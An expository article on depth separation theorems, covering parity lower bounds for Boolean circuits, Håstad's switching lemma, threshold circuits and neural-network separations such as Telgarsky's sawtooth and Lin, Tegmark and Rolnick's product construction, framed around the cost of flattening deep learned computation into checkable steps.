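# Depth separation theorems and the cost of flattening deep learned computation

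## Depth, size and what it means to flatten a computation

Depth separation theorems compare computing a function with many layers of simple parts to computing it with few layers. In a typical theorem, a deep arrangement can compute some particular function with a modest number of parts, while every shallow arrangement needs exponentially many. Complexity theorists proved the first such theorems for logic circuits in the early 1980s, and most of those for neural networks came in the 2010s.

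The theorems matter to anyone who wants to check how a trained neural network reaches a judgment, such as that a bank should refuse a loan. The network passes numbers through many layers, and nobody can follow those numbers directly. A list of steps would let a person check the judgment one step at a time, but if writing that list requires cutting the depth, the list may be impossibly long. People disagree about whether it does require this, and about whether networks learn the kind of function that needs a much larger network when the depth is cut.

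### Circuits and networks

A circuit is a computation drawn as gates joined by wires, without loops. Each gate applies a simple operation to its inputs: AND outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, OR outputs 1 when at least one of them is, and NOT swaps 0 and 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. *Separating Circuits* (Xu, 2021) uses these definitions and, like most work in the field, lets a circuit read each input bit and its opposite without counting the NOT gates this requires. Theorists can do this because moving NOT gates from the middle of a circuit to its inputs at most doubles the number of gates and adds no depth.

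The number of inputs each gate may have limits how shallow a circuit can be. With two-input gates, a gate k levels up can depend on at most 2^k input bits, so any function that depends on all n of its bits needs depth at least log₂ n, a bound that appears in *Circuit Depth Reductions* (2018). For example, a function that depends on all 32 of its bits needs at least five levels. Theorems about reducing depth to a fixed number therefore have to allow AND and OR gates with any number of inputs.

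A feedforward neural network has the same general shape as a circuit. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. A ReLU neuron outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A threshold gate outputs 1 when the total reaches a set value and 0 otherwise. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, treat a circuit of threshold gates as a neural network whose inputs are bits. An AND of k bits is a threshold gate that outputs 1 when the bits sum to k, and an OR is one that outputs 1 when they sum to at least 1. So a circuit of ANDs and ORs is a narrow kind of neural network, with gates as neurons and levels as layers.

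The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the width of a network is the largest number of neurons in any one of them. Authors count depth differently, which causes confusion when comparing theorems. Vardi and Shamir count every layer of neurons including the output, so a depth-k network has k−1 hidden layers, and a depth-2 network has one. An OR gate fed by a row of AND gates also has depth 2, and the AND gates are its one hidden layer.

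### One hidden layer is always enough

Depth is never strictly necessary. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with a single hidden layer, which compute sums of the form

G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N).

Each σ term is one hidden neuron, with input weights y, a constant θ and an output weight α. The function σ can be any continuous curve that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. In the universal approximation theorem, Cybenko proved that for every continuous function on the unit cube (all n inputs between 0 and 1) and every tolerance ε above zero, some such sum stays within ε of the function everywhere on the cube.

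His proof assumes, for contradiction, that the sums cannot get close to some continuous function. A standard theorem of functional analysis then gives a nonzero weighting of the points of the cube, positive in some places and negative in others, under which every one of these sums has a weighted total of zero. As a single neuron's weights are scaled up, its output approaches a step, 1 on one side of a flat cut through the cube and 0 on the other. The weighting must therefore give a total of zero to every piece that a flat cut separates off. Only a weighting that is zero everywhere can do that, which contradicts the weighting being nonzero. The proof gives no bound on N.

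Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar theorem by a different route. They also showed that m hidden neurons are enough to match given values exactly at m points. A function of n bits has 2^n possible inputs, so 2^n hidden neurons are always enough. For bits, a simple construction shows this directly: take one threshold neuron for each input on which the answer should be 1, and add up their outputs. This network is a lookup table, so it works for any such function, but it can need too many neurons to be practical when n is large.

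So the question is how large the network must be. Hornik and colleagues said that their results do not address how many units a given accuracy requires. Cybenko suspected that the overwhelming majority of problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

He was right about functions of bits, but for most of them adding depth doesn't help. There are 2^(2^n) different functions of n bits, and Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017) point out in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that a network for a generic function takes at least 2^n bits to describe, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe once n passes 260. Claude Shannon's 1949 counting argument, which Xu reproduces, shows that nearly all functions of n bits need about 2^n/n two-input gates, however the gates are arranged. Depth separation is about the exceptions, which are functions that a small network can compute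 at some depth but not at a shallower one.

### The cost of flattening

To flatten a network or circuit is to replace it with one of smaller depth that computes the same function, exactly or approximately. Lin and colleagues define the cost of doing so as a ratio:

C(f, ℓ, ε) = min N(g) / N(f).

Here f is the original network and N counts the neurons in the hidden layers. The minimum is over all networks g that have ℓ hidden layers, fewer than f has, and that stay within error ε of f. A cost of 1,000 means that the smallest such g has 1,000 times as many hidden neurons as f. Lin and colleagues call any result with a cost above 1 a "no-flattening theorem", so even a slight increase in size qualifies, but it is exponential costs that would rule out flattening in practice.

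They give a second version of the formula that counts connections (the non-zero weights) instead of neurons, and the two versions can give very different results. Consider a network with no activation function, so that each layer is just a matrix, and let 1,000 inputs pass through a hidden layer of 10 neurons to 1,000 outputs. Multiplying the two matrices together removes the hidden neurons without changing the output, so flattening reduces the number of neurons. But the original network had 20,000 connections, and the single matrix generally has a million, so the cost in connections is 50, which is inconvenient but far from exponential.

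A flattening cost is defined only for a given ℓ and ε. Loosening ε never raises the cost, because every g that met the stricter tolerance still qualifies. Allowing more layers usually lowers it, sometimes enormously. The cost also depends on how error is measured, since a network that is slightly wrong on every input differs from one that is right on most inputs and very wrong on the rest. The denominator is the size of the original network f, so the cost can be below 1 if f is larger than necessary, and training does not guarantee the smallest network for the job. Depth separation theorems avoid this problem by comparing a known small deep network with every possible shallow one.

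### Parity, deep and flat

The standard example is parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of ones among n bits is odd. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so it computes the parity of two bits. To compute the parity of 32 bits, a circuit can feed 16 pairs of bits to XOR gates, then pair up the 16 results, and so on until one bit remains. This tree has 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 gates in five levels, the fewest levels possible with two-input gates. For n bits, the tree has n−1 gates.

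An XOR gate computes the parity of two bits, but allowing such gates makes little difference to the comparison with AND and OR. "a XOR b" is the same as "(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)", which is three gates, so 93 gates in ten levels can compute the parity of 32 bits without XOR. *Some Results on the Circuit Complexity of Bounded Width Circuits* (2018) repeats Claus-Peter Schnorr's argument that 3(n−1) is also the minimum for two-input gates without XOR. Fixing one well-chosen input bit makes at least three gates redundant, and the remaining gates still have to compute the parity of the other n−1 bits, or its opposite.

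Flattening the tree to two levels gives an OR of ANDs. Each AND, or term, is a condition on some of the input bits, such as "bit 1 is one and bit 2 is zero and bit 3 is zero", and the OR outputs 1 when at least one term is true. If a term leaves out a bit, we can flip that bit in any input that makes the term true. The term stays true, but the number of ones changes by one, so the circuit outputs 1 for two inputs of opposite parity and is wrong about one of them. Every term must therefore mention all n bits, so it is true for exactly one input, and each of the 2^(n−1) inputs with an odd number of ones needs its own term.

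For n = 32, that is 2,147,483,648 terms compared with 31 gates, or about 69 million times as many (23 million times for the 93-gate version). An AND of ORs gives the same count. The step about the missing bit also completes the proof for larger fixed depths, which Wesonga (2026) checked by machine in *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean*. At those depths the size is still exponential, but in a root of n.

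The sizes so far are for a circuit that is never wrong. A circuit that is allowed some errors can be much smaller. *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020) gives an OR of ANDs with 2^((1−2ε)n) terms that computes parity on all but a fraction ε of the inputs. For ε = 1/4, a circuit can split the 32 bits into two halves and output 1 when either half has odd parity. Each half needs 2^15 terms, so the total is 65,536, far fewer than an exact circuit needs. But the answer is wrong whenever both halves are odd, which happens for a quarter of the inputs, too often for the circuit to be reliable.

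The same paper cites a lower bound by Ravi Boppana and Johan Håstad of 2^(n/16) terms for an error of one in a hundred. This bound is exponential, but for 32 bits it guarantees only that at least four terms are needed. The bound becomes large only for long inputs, reaching 2^100 terms at 1,600 bits.

The choice of gates matters even more than the tolerance. With threshold gates, a shallow circuit can compute the parity of 32 bits using one hidden layer of 32 neurons. Neuron k outputs 1 when at least k of the input bits are ones, and the circuit adds the neurons' outputs with weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. If m bits are ones, the first m neurons output 1, and the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − … is 1 when m is odd and 0 when m is even. Flattening parity into an OR of ANDs takes an enormous number of gates, but a network with one hidden layer needs very few, so separations between neural networks have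 to rest on other functions, such as the product of n numbers.

### Three kinds of list

A "list of checkable steps" can mean at least three things, and parity comes out very differently under each.

Flattening a computation can mean turning it into a list of rules that refer only to the raw inputs, not to the results of other rules. An OR of ANDs is such a list. For the parity of 32 bits, the list has about two billion rules, each naming all 32 bits. Checking one rule against an input is easy. A single matching rule shows that the parity is odd, but showing that it is even requires establishing that every rule fails to match.

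It can also mean a transcript, in which each step may use the results of earlier steps. Parity then takes 31 lines. The first might read "bits 1 and 2 together: odd", and the seventeenth would combine lines 1 and 2. This transcript is the XOR tree written in words, with the same depth, and a reader can check any line by looking at two earlier values.

Flattening can also mean an exchange of which a judge reads only a part. The judge is a limited checker who has to decide whether a claimed result is right. In the best-known form, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and each tries to expose the other's errors. Suppose one of them claims that the 32 bits have odd parity and states the parity of each half. If the claim is false, either the two stated parities do not add up to odd, which the judge can see at once, or at least one of them is wrong and the opponent can point to it.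 The debaters then split that half in the same way. After at most five splits a single bit is left, and the judge looks it up. The judge has then read only a handful of claims from an argument that has 31 steps in full.

One view is that flattening a computation makes it exponentially larger, so a deep learned judgment will in general have no short equivalent in shallow rules. Another is that trained networks stay close to shallow ones, because training finds much simpler functions than those in the theorems. A third is that a checkable list can itself be deep, because its steps can build on one another as a network's layers do.

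## The view that flattening is exponentially costly: the proof for Boolean circuits

The best evidence that flattening makes a computation exponentially larger comes from circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, where it has been proved. A circuit with only two levels of gates needs 2^(n−1) terms to compute the parity of n bits, but a list of rules might reasonably have a few more levels. Between 1981 and 1986, complexity theorists worked out that a circuit of any fixed depth k still needs exponentially many gates to compute parity, though the exponent is about n^(1/(k−1)) instead of n.

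Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved the first lower bound that grows faster than every polynomial. *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (Rossman, Servedio and Tan, 2015) gives it as n raised to an iterated logarithm of n, with 3k−6 logarithms for depth k. This exponent grows very slowly. For a million bits and three levels, it is log log log n, or about 2.1 (all logarithms here are to base 2). Miklós Ajtai independently proved a stronger bound, in which the exponent is a multiple of log n. Andrew Yao then proved the first exponential bound, 2^(n^(1/(4k))), and Johan Håstad, in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits* (1986), improved the inner exponent from 1/(4k) to 1/(k−1), which is close to the best possible. At three levels, Yao's exponent, n^(1/12), reaches 1,000 only when n is 10^36, while Håstad's, n^(1/2), reaches it when n is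 a million.

### How the proof removes a level

All of these proofs work by removing levels until only two are left. Suppose a three-level circuit for parity is an OR of ANDs of ORs. Any function can be written as either an AND of ORs or an OR of ANDs, so we can rewrite each AND of ORs at the bottom as an OR of ANDs. The top OR then takes its inputs directly from other ORs, and these two levels merge into one. The result is a two-level circuit for parity, which has to be huge.

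But the rewriting itself may have made the two-level circuit huge. For example, an AND of 100 ORs, each with its own two bits, becomes an OR of 2^100 ANDs, because each AND picks one bit from every OR. So we can't yet infer anything about the three-level circuit at the start from the size of the two-level circuit at the end.

Furst, Saxe and Sipser got around this by first fixing most of the input bits with a random restriction, which leaves each bit free with some small probability p and otherwise sets it to 0 or 1 with equal probability. A single input of 1 determines the output of an OR gate, and a single 0 determines the output of an AND gate, so many gates become constants. But whichever bits are fixed, the simplified circuit must still compute the parity of the free bits or its negation.

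Håstad's switching lemma bounds how much simpler a random restriction makes the circuit. It applies to an AND of ORs in which every OR has at most t inputs. After the restriction, the probability that we cannot write the result as an OR of ANDs with fewer than s inputs each is at most α^s, where α is less than 5pt when p is small. This bound does not depend on the number of ORs.

To see why, we go through the ORs one at a time. If the restriction makes an OR true, it drops out of the AND. If not, none of its inputs is 1, so each is either 0 or still free. Given this, a particular input is free with probability 2p/(1+p), or roughly 2p, so the chance that any of the t inputs is free is at most about 2pt. If none is free, which is likely, the OR is 0, so the whole AND is 0 and there is nothing left to write. A large AND can therefore appear in the rewritten version only if successive ORs stay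 undecided, each adding a few more free bits, and the probability of this shrinks geometrically with the total number of free bits needed.

Håstad makes this precise by induction on the number of ORs. The delicate step is showing that knowing how the earlier ORs came out doesn't make free bits more likely in the later ones. This holds because leaving bits free never makes it more likely that a restriction has forced a function to be true.

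Suppose that a three-level circuit computes the parity of a million bits, that each of its bottom gates has at most 100 inputs, and that it has at most 2^100 gates above the bottom level.

1. Leave each bit free with probability 1/1,000. Then α is about 0.42, and each two-level piece at the bottom fails to switch with probability at most 0.42^100, or about 10^−38.
2. There are at most 2^100 pieces, about 10^30, so the probability that any of them fails is around one in a hundred million.
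3. The expected number of free bits is 1,000, and Håstad notes that the chance of having at least the expected number is better than one in three. So at least one restriction makes every piece switch and also leaves 1,000 bits free. Choose that one.
4. Switch every piece and merge the two adjacent levels. We now have a two-level circuit for the parity of at least 1,000 bits, and none of its bottom gates has more than 100 inputs.
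5. In a two-level parity circuit, every bottom gate must mention every bit. This is a contradiction, so the original circuit cannot exist.

The assumption about bottom gates is easy to satisfy. A preliminary restriction that leaves one bit in ten free almost certainly fixes the outputs of the gates with too many inputs or reduces their number of inputs. The proof still works if switching creates an enormous number of new bottom gates, because it counts only the gates above the bottom level and requires only that bottom gates have few inputs.

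For a deeper circuit, we repeat the procedure. Each round removes one level and divides the number of free bits by n^(1/(k−1)). The exponent in the theorem comes from this repeated division. For example, a seven-level circuit on a million bits goes through five rounds, which leave 100,000 free bits, then 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10.

Håstad points out that the argument uses very little about parity. It needs only a function that is hard for two-level circuits and stays hard when we fix most of its inputs. Majority, which outputs 1 when at least half the bits are ones, has both properties, and Håstad proves the same lower bound for it.

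### What a few more levels are worth

The exponent falls very quickly as the circuit gets deeper. It also describes real circuits, because a simple construction comes close to the lower bound. For three levels, split a million bits into 1,000 groups of 1,000, compute the parity of each group with a two-level circuit, and compute the parity of the 1,000 results with another. That makes four levels, but if we write the upper circuit as an AND of ORs and the lower ones as ORs of ANDs, the two middle levels are both ORs and merge. Taller trees with smaller groups give the deeper circuits. For a million bits, the sizes are roughly these:

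| Levels | Exponent n^(1/(k−1)) | Gates in the construction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 2^999,999 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10^304 |
| 4 | 100 | 10^34 |
| 7 | 10 | 114 million |

An unflattened circuit for the same problem has about 3 million two-input gates in 40 levels. Flattening it to seven levels therefore multiplies the number of gates by at most 38, while flattening it to three takes more gates than there are atoms in the universe. A person still could not read the seven-level circuit, since it would take almost eleven years at one gate a second for eight hours a day. But the unflattened circuit would take more than three months, so most of the difficulty there comes from the length of the input.

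The exponents in the table ignore constants, which matter at this scale. Håstad's theorem rules out circuits with 2^(c·n^(1/(k−1))) gates, where c is (1/10)^(k/(k−1)), but only when n is large enough for the depth. If we ignore that condition and apply the formula to a million input bits, it gives about 3 billion gates at three levels and fewer than two at seven. So the theorem gives a strong bound for very flat circuits or very long inputs, but no useful bound for a moderately flat circuit of ordinary size.

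To compute the parity of n bits with a number of gates polynomial in n, a circuit needs a depth of about log n / log log n, and that depth is also sufficient. This is only slightly less than the log n levels of the XOR tree. The tree can therefore be flattened a little while the gate count stays polynomial, but at any fixed depth the number of gates grows faster than any polynomial in n.

All these circuits can reuse a gate's result any number of times. In a formula, each gate feeds only one other gate, so a result that two later gates need has to be computed twice. Rossman (2015), in *The Average Sensitivity of Bounded-Depth Formulas*, proved a tight lower bound on the size of depth d+1 formulas for the parity of n bits, with an exponent proportional to d(n^(1/d) − 1). For a million bits at seven levels, this expression equals 54, compared with 10 for circuits. The larger exponent would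 also apply to a written list of steps in which each result could be used only once.

### Functions that separate each depth from the next

Parity is hard at every fixed depth, so it shows that no fixed number of levels is enough for every function, but not that four levels can do more than three. To show that, Sipser introduced functions computed by a tree of alternating AND and OR gates in which each input bit appears once.

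For example, suppose a firm has 100 divisions, each with 100 teams of 100 people, and we want to know whether some division has a trained first-aider in every team. With one input bit per person, a three-level circuit (an OR of ANDs of ORs) can check this with 10,101 gates. A flat list of rules (an OR of ANDs) needs a separate rule for every way of choosing one person from each team in a division. Each division has 100^100 such choices, so the list has 10^202 rules, none of them redundant. The other two-level form, an AND of ORs, needs 10^200 clauses, which is also far too many to write out.

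Sipser proved that his depth-k functions need more than polynomially many gates at depth k−1. Håstad raised this to an exponential bound, 2^(n^(c/k)) for some constant c. The proof again removes levels, but ordinary random restrictions no longer work. A restriction that makes shallow circuits trivial also makes the function trivial, because the function itself has a shallow circuit. If we set nearly all of the firm's bits by coin tosses, almost every team gets a first-aider and the answer is simply yes.

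Håstad therefore designed restrictions to fit the tree. They treat the inputs of each bottom gate as a block, and either fix the gate's output or reduce it to a single free bit. The tree loses its bottom level but keeps the rest of its structure, and a second version of the switching lemma shows that the circuit under test also loses a level. Repeating this leaves a two-level circuit that is too small to compute what remains of the tree, which is a contradiction.

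### Circuits that are right slightly more than half the time

Lower bounds for exact circuits don't rule out a small, flat circuit that is right on nearly all inputs, and a person who wanted to check a learned judgment would probably accept one. For parity, further work ruled out such circuits too. Håstad (2012), in *On the correlation of parity and small-depth circuits*, proved that the correlation between the parity of n bits and a circuit with S gates and depth k is at most 2^(−c·n/(log S)^(k−1)), where the correlation is the share of inputs the circuit gets right minus the share it gets wrong. With a million bits, depth 3 and 2^100 gates, that is about 2^−100 if we ignore the constant c, so in practice the circuit is no better than a coin toss.

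Sipser's functions are harder to deal with, because the versions in Håstad's 1986 proof give the same answer on most inputs. In the firm, always saying yes is right almost every time if the bits are random. Ryan O'Donnell and Karl Wimmer made the first progress in 2007 with a three-level function. Any two-level circuit with fewer than around 2^(n/log n) gates gets this function wrong on at least 1% of inputs.

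Rossman and colleagues settled the general case with a balanced version of Sipser's tree. For each depth k, they give a function that a small depth-k circuit computes, but that every depth-(k−1) circuit with at most 2^(n^(1/(6(k−1)))) gates gets right on barely more than half the inputs. The margin over one half shrinks as a power of n. It could not shrink much faster, because for any function computable without NOT gates, either a constant answer or the value of some input bit beats chance by about 1/n.

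Rossman and colleagues needed restrictions that would collapse the shallow circuit, preserve the target function, and, when applied one after another, produce a uniformly random input. Without the third property, the conclusion would hold only for some peculiar set of inputs. Ordinary random restrictions destroy the target function, and Håstad's block restrictions do not combine to produce uniformly random inputs. The proof therefore used random projections, which can fix bits and can also replace a whole group of bits with copies of one new bit.

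The 2015 theorem covers depths up to about √(log n) / log log n. Håstad's *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for higher depths* (2016) extended this to about log n / log log n, and the two proofs led to a joint journal article, *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for boolean circuits* (Håstad, Rossman and colleagues, 2017). These bounds are even less useful for moderate inputs than those for parity. For cutting three levels to two, the exponent in the 2015 theorem is n^(1/12), which reaches 100 only for inputs of 10^24 bits.

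The same theorem also refutes a more hopeful idea, that a function whose output rarely depends on any single input bit can always be approximated by a reasonably small shallow circuit. The idea comes from a bound on average sensitivity, the expected number of input bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time. Ravi Boppana proved that a circuit with S gates and depth k has an average sensitivity of at most about (log S)^(k−1). Parity has average sensitivity n, the maximum, so Boppana's result also gives a one-line proof of the parity bound.

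Rossman and colleagues show that low average sensitivity does not guarantee that a function has a small, shallow circuit. They construct a function that can be computed without NOT gates and whose average sensitivity is only about log n. A circuit of depth √(log log n), which is roughly 2 for a million bits, cannot compute it noticeably better than chance unless the circuit's size grows faster than 2^((log n)^c) for every constant c. The result does not show that learned judgments behave like this function, but it does mean that their low sensitivity alone is not a good enough reason to expect that small, shallow circuits can compute them.

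### The price depends on the gates

All of these bounds are for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. A two-level threshold circuit can compute the parity of a million bits with only 1,000,001 gates, about a third as many as the deep AND/OR circuit, so flattening reduces the gate count. But the threshold circuit has a trillion wires, because each gate on the bottom level is connected to every bit, while the deep circuit has about 6 million. Flattening therefore multiplies the number of wires by about 170,000, which is still far from an exponential increase.

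Theorists used the inner product modulo 2 to show that depth helps threshold circuits. This function takes two strings of m bits and computes whether the number of positions where both have a one is odd. For 1101 and 1011, both have a one in the first and last positions, so the number is two and the answer is no. A circuit with three levels is enough to compute the function. The first level has one AND gate per position, and the other two are the two-level threshold circuit for parity. For strings of 100 bits, the circuit has 201 gates.

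András Hajnal and co-authors proved in 1987 that a two-level circuit of threshold gates needs exponentially many gates to compute this function if the weights are whole numbers that grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length. Their argument uses the fact that the output gate takes a weighted vote of the gates below it. If the weights are limited and the vote is always right, at least one of those gates must match the function more often than chance, with an advantage of roughly 1 divided by the total weight.

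The pairs of strings can be arranged in a table, with a row for each first string and a column for each second string. A bottom gate adds a total from the first string to a total from the second and compares the sum with a fixed value. Small weights allow few possible totals, so once the rows and columns are sorted by total, the gate divides the table into a few rectangular blocks. In any such block, the number of pairs with an odd inner product differs from the number with an even one by at most 2^(−m/2) of the table. No single gate can therefore have much of an advantage, so the circuit needs a great many gates. For 100-bit strings and weights between −100 and 100, the argument shows that a two-level circuit needs more than 200 million gates, whereas 201 are enough with three levels.

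The proof depends on the limit on weights. Vardi and Shamir note that nobody has separated two levels of threshold gates from any larger fixed number of levels when the weights can be any size. They also cite results showing that one extra level is enough to replace large weights with small ones, with a polynomial increase in circuit size.

### Methods that flatten any circuit of a given type

The functions in these theorems were built to be hard to flatten. Other theorems limit how much flattening can increase the size of any circuit of a given type. As Rossman and colleagues report, Maria Klawe and co-authors showed in 1984 that every formula with no NOT gates and a number of gates proportional to n has a depth-k version of size at most exp(O(k·n^(1/(k−1)))). If we ignore the constant, the exponent for a million bits is 3,000 at three levels and 70 at seven. For this class of formulas,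 the increase in size is therefore much like that for parity, and it also falls quickly as more levels are allowed.

In 1977, Leslie Valiant found a more general method, which converts circuits of two-input gates with size proportional to n and depth proportional to log n into three-level circuits with 2^(O(n/log log n)) gates. He showed that cutting about n/log log n wires leaves only short paths in the circuit. Each cut wire then depends on only a few inputs and other cut wires, so a small two-level circuit can check its value. The flattened circuit is an OR over every assignment of values to the cut wires, and for each assignment an AND checks that the values are consistent and that the output is 1.

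The size is subexponential because n/log log n becomes a vanishing fraction of n as n grows. But log log n is only 4.3 for a million bits, so the exponent is still about 230,000, even ignoring constants. Most entries in the list give the cut wires values that are wrong for the input at hand, and anyone who already had the right values would need to check only one entry.

*Circuit Depth Reductions* drops Valiant's condition on depth. It shows that any circuit with s two-input gates is equivalent to an OR of at most 2^(s/3.9) pieces, each an AND of ORs with at most 16 inputs. A lookup table for n inputs needs at most 2^n terms, so the bound improves on it only for circuits with fewer than about 3.9n gates.

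The largest savings are for arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers and whose outputs are polynomials. Manindra Agrawal and V. Vinay showed in 2008 that these can be reduced to depth 4 with a subexponential increase in size, and Pascal Koiran and Sébastien Tavenas later improved the bound. A polynomial of degree d in n variables that has a circuit of polynomial size also has one of depth 4 with about n^(O(√d)) gates. In 2013, Ankit Gupta and co-authors reduced the depth to 3 with a similar increase in size, for circuits that may use any rational numbers.

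The square root comes from splitting the computation in the middle, as in the three-level circuit for parity. The depth-4 circuit is a sum of products, each with about √d factors, and each factor is a polynomial of degree about √d, small enough to write out term by term. With 100 variables and degree 100, writing out the whole polynomial could take nearly 10^59 terms. The depth-4 circuit takes about 10^20 gates, again ignoring constants, which is far fewer but still too many for anyone to read.

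## The same view for neural networks: sawtooth waves, products and radial functions

Since one small hidden layer can compute parity, researchers needed other functions to show that flattening a neural network can require exponentially more neurons. Between 2015 and 2017, they used sawtooth waves with a huge number of teeth, products of many numbers, and functions of the distance from a central point.

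### A wave with half a million teeth

The simplest proof needs only one input, a number x between 0 and 1. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, started from the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. On this range, two ReLU neurons compute it:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

Up to 1/2, the second neuron outputs 0, so the slope is 2. After that, the second neuron contributes a slope of −4, so the total slope is −2.

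Feeding the output of one tent map into another produces two teeth. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, the first output rises from 0 to 1, so the second map traces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, the first output falls back to 0, and the second map traces another tent. Each further copy doubles the number of teeth, so k copies give a sawtooth wave with 2^(k−1) teeth and 2^k straight pieces. Each copy uses two neurons and one hidden layer, so 20 copies produce 524,288 teeth with 40 neurons.

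A network with one hidden layer needs at least one neuron for each bend in its output. As x increases, the output of a ReLU neuron bends at most once, at the point where its total crosses zero, and a weighted sum of neurons can bend only where one of them does. The sawtooth has 1,048,576 straight pieces and therefore 1,048,575 bends, so the flat network needs at least 1,048,575 neurons, about 26,000 times as many as the deep one.

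Telgarsky's proof for other depths counts pieces in the same way. If we add a function with a pieces to one with b pieces, the sum has at most a + b pieces. If we feed one into the other, the result can have as many as a·b, because each piece of the inner function can pass through every piece of the outer one. Neurons in the same layer therefore add pieces, but each new layer can multiply the total, so a network with l layers of m ReLU neurons has at most (2m)^l pieces.

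The wave computes whether a whole number is odd, so it is less artificial than it looks. If the input is i/2^20 for a whole number i, the output is 1 when i is odd and 0 when i is even. Each tent map folds the range in half without changing whether the numerator is odd. For example, with four maps and the input 13/16, the outputs are 3/8, 3/4, 1/2 and 1, so 13 is odd. A person could work through all 20 folds in a few minutes.

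The flat network still fails when some errors are allowed. Telgarsky scored networks on the points i/2^k only by whether the output falls on the correct side of 1/2. A function with t pieces crosses 1/2 at most 2t − 1 times, so it divides the points into at most 2t runs, with the same answer throughout each. The correct answers alternate, so at least a third of the points in any run of three or more are wrong. For 20 copies, a hidden layer of 100,000 neurons still gets more than 20% of the points wrong.

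*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) proves a theorem of this kind for every depth. For each k, a ReLU network with 2k³ + 6 layers and 3k³ + 9 neurons computes a sawtooth, again made by composing copies of the tent map, this time k³ + 2 of them. Any network with at most k layers and 2^k ReLU neurons differs from this sawtooth by at least 1/64 on average over inputs between 0 and 1. For comparison, always answering 1/2 gives an average error of 1/4.

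The theorem is weak for small k because, up to k = 12, the shallow networks it rules out have fewer neurons than the deep network. It first implies that flattening requires more neurons at k = 13, where the deep network has 4,400 layers and 6,600 neurons and the excluded networks have up to 13 layers and 8,192 neurons. The theorem uses k³ partly because Telgarsky also allowed gates that compute polynomials. For ReLU neurons, k² + 2 copies are enough, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the theorem in that form.

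Telgarsky's theorem also covers weighted sums of decision trees, which matter here because people often use trees as readable substitutes for networks. A tree with N nodes cuts a line into at most N intervals, and a sum of trees has at most as many intervals as its trees have in total. The 20-copy wave divides the line into stretches where it stays above or below 1/2. A sum of trees with 262,144 nodes in total would still be on the wrong side of 1/2 for at least a quarter of those stretches.

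The most serious weakness of the example is its steepness. The slope of the wave is 2^k, so with 20 copies a change of one millionth in the input can move the output from 0 to 1. Telgarsky acknowledged this and noted that a statistical analysis based on slopes could hide the benefit of depth. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) makes the objection precise by measuring networks by a norm of their weights instead of their number of neurons. The sawtooth with L copies has a norm of at least (2^L − 1)·2^L at any depth, or about a trillion for 20 copies, so depth brings little or no advantage by this measure. No weight in the tent-map network exceeds 4, so the norm is large only because it builds up across the layers.

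The right measure depends on the purpose. For someone who has to read a list of rules, the neuron count is the closer guide because it reflects how many rules there are. But the wave's steepness is a good reason to doubt that it resembles a useful judgment. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that deep networks suit vision, language and speech because these have a hierarchical structure. That may well be true, but the sawtooth theorem is not evidence for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the theorem is about some explicit functions and does not establish that practical tasks share their structure.

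### Multiplying n numbers

Multiplication is a more ordinary function than a sawtooth wave, and its slope need not be large. Lin and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer needs 2^n neurons to multiply n numbers, while a deep network needs about 4n.

The deep network uses the identity (u+v)² − (u−v)² = 4uv, which turns squaring into multiplication. Any smooth activation function σ that is not a straight line has a curved part. If we shift the neuron's constant so that this part sits at zero, σ(z) + σ(−z) is a constant plus a multiple of z², plus terms that are much smaller when z is small. Four neurons that receive u+v, −u−v, u−v and v−u can therefore multiply two small numbers, and the network can scale larger ones down first and scale the result back up. For 32 numbers, a tree of 31 multiplications takes 124 neurons in five hidden layers. (Lin and colleagues use the rounder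 figure of 4n, which would be 128, although their paper prints 160.)

To do it all in one hidden layer, they generalised the formula for two numbers:

x₁x₂…xₙ ≈ (1 / (2ⁿ n! σₙ)) · Σ s₁s₂…sₙ σ(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ).

Each s is +1 or −1, and the sum runs over all 2^n choices of signs, with one neuron per choice. The number σₙ is the coefficient of zⁿ in the power series of σ(z).

We can see why this works by expanding every neuron as a power series. A term that leaves out some variable, such as x₃, has the same value for s₃ = +1 and s₃ = −1, but the factor s₁s₂…sₙ changes sign, so the two copies cancel. Only terms that contain every variable remain, and the one of lowest degree is the product itself. The argument closely resembles the one for parity, where a rule that left out a bit could not be correct.

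It is harder to prove that fewer than 2^n neurons are not enough. Suppose that a network with m neurons computes the product. For any set S of the variables, differentiating the output with respect to each variable in S must leave the product of the remaining variables. It also multiplies each neuron's contribution by its input weights for the variables in S. We can put these multipliers in a table with a row for each of the 2^n sets and a column for each neuron. If m is less than 2^n, the table has more rows than columns, so some weighted combination of the rows, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. The same combination of derivatives then gives an equation in which different products, such as x₁x₂ and x₁x₃, cancel for all values of the variables. This is impossible, so m must be at least 2^n.

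For 32 numbers, that is 4,294,967,296 neurons, or about 35 million times as many as the tree.

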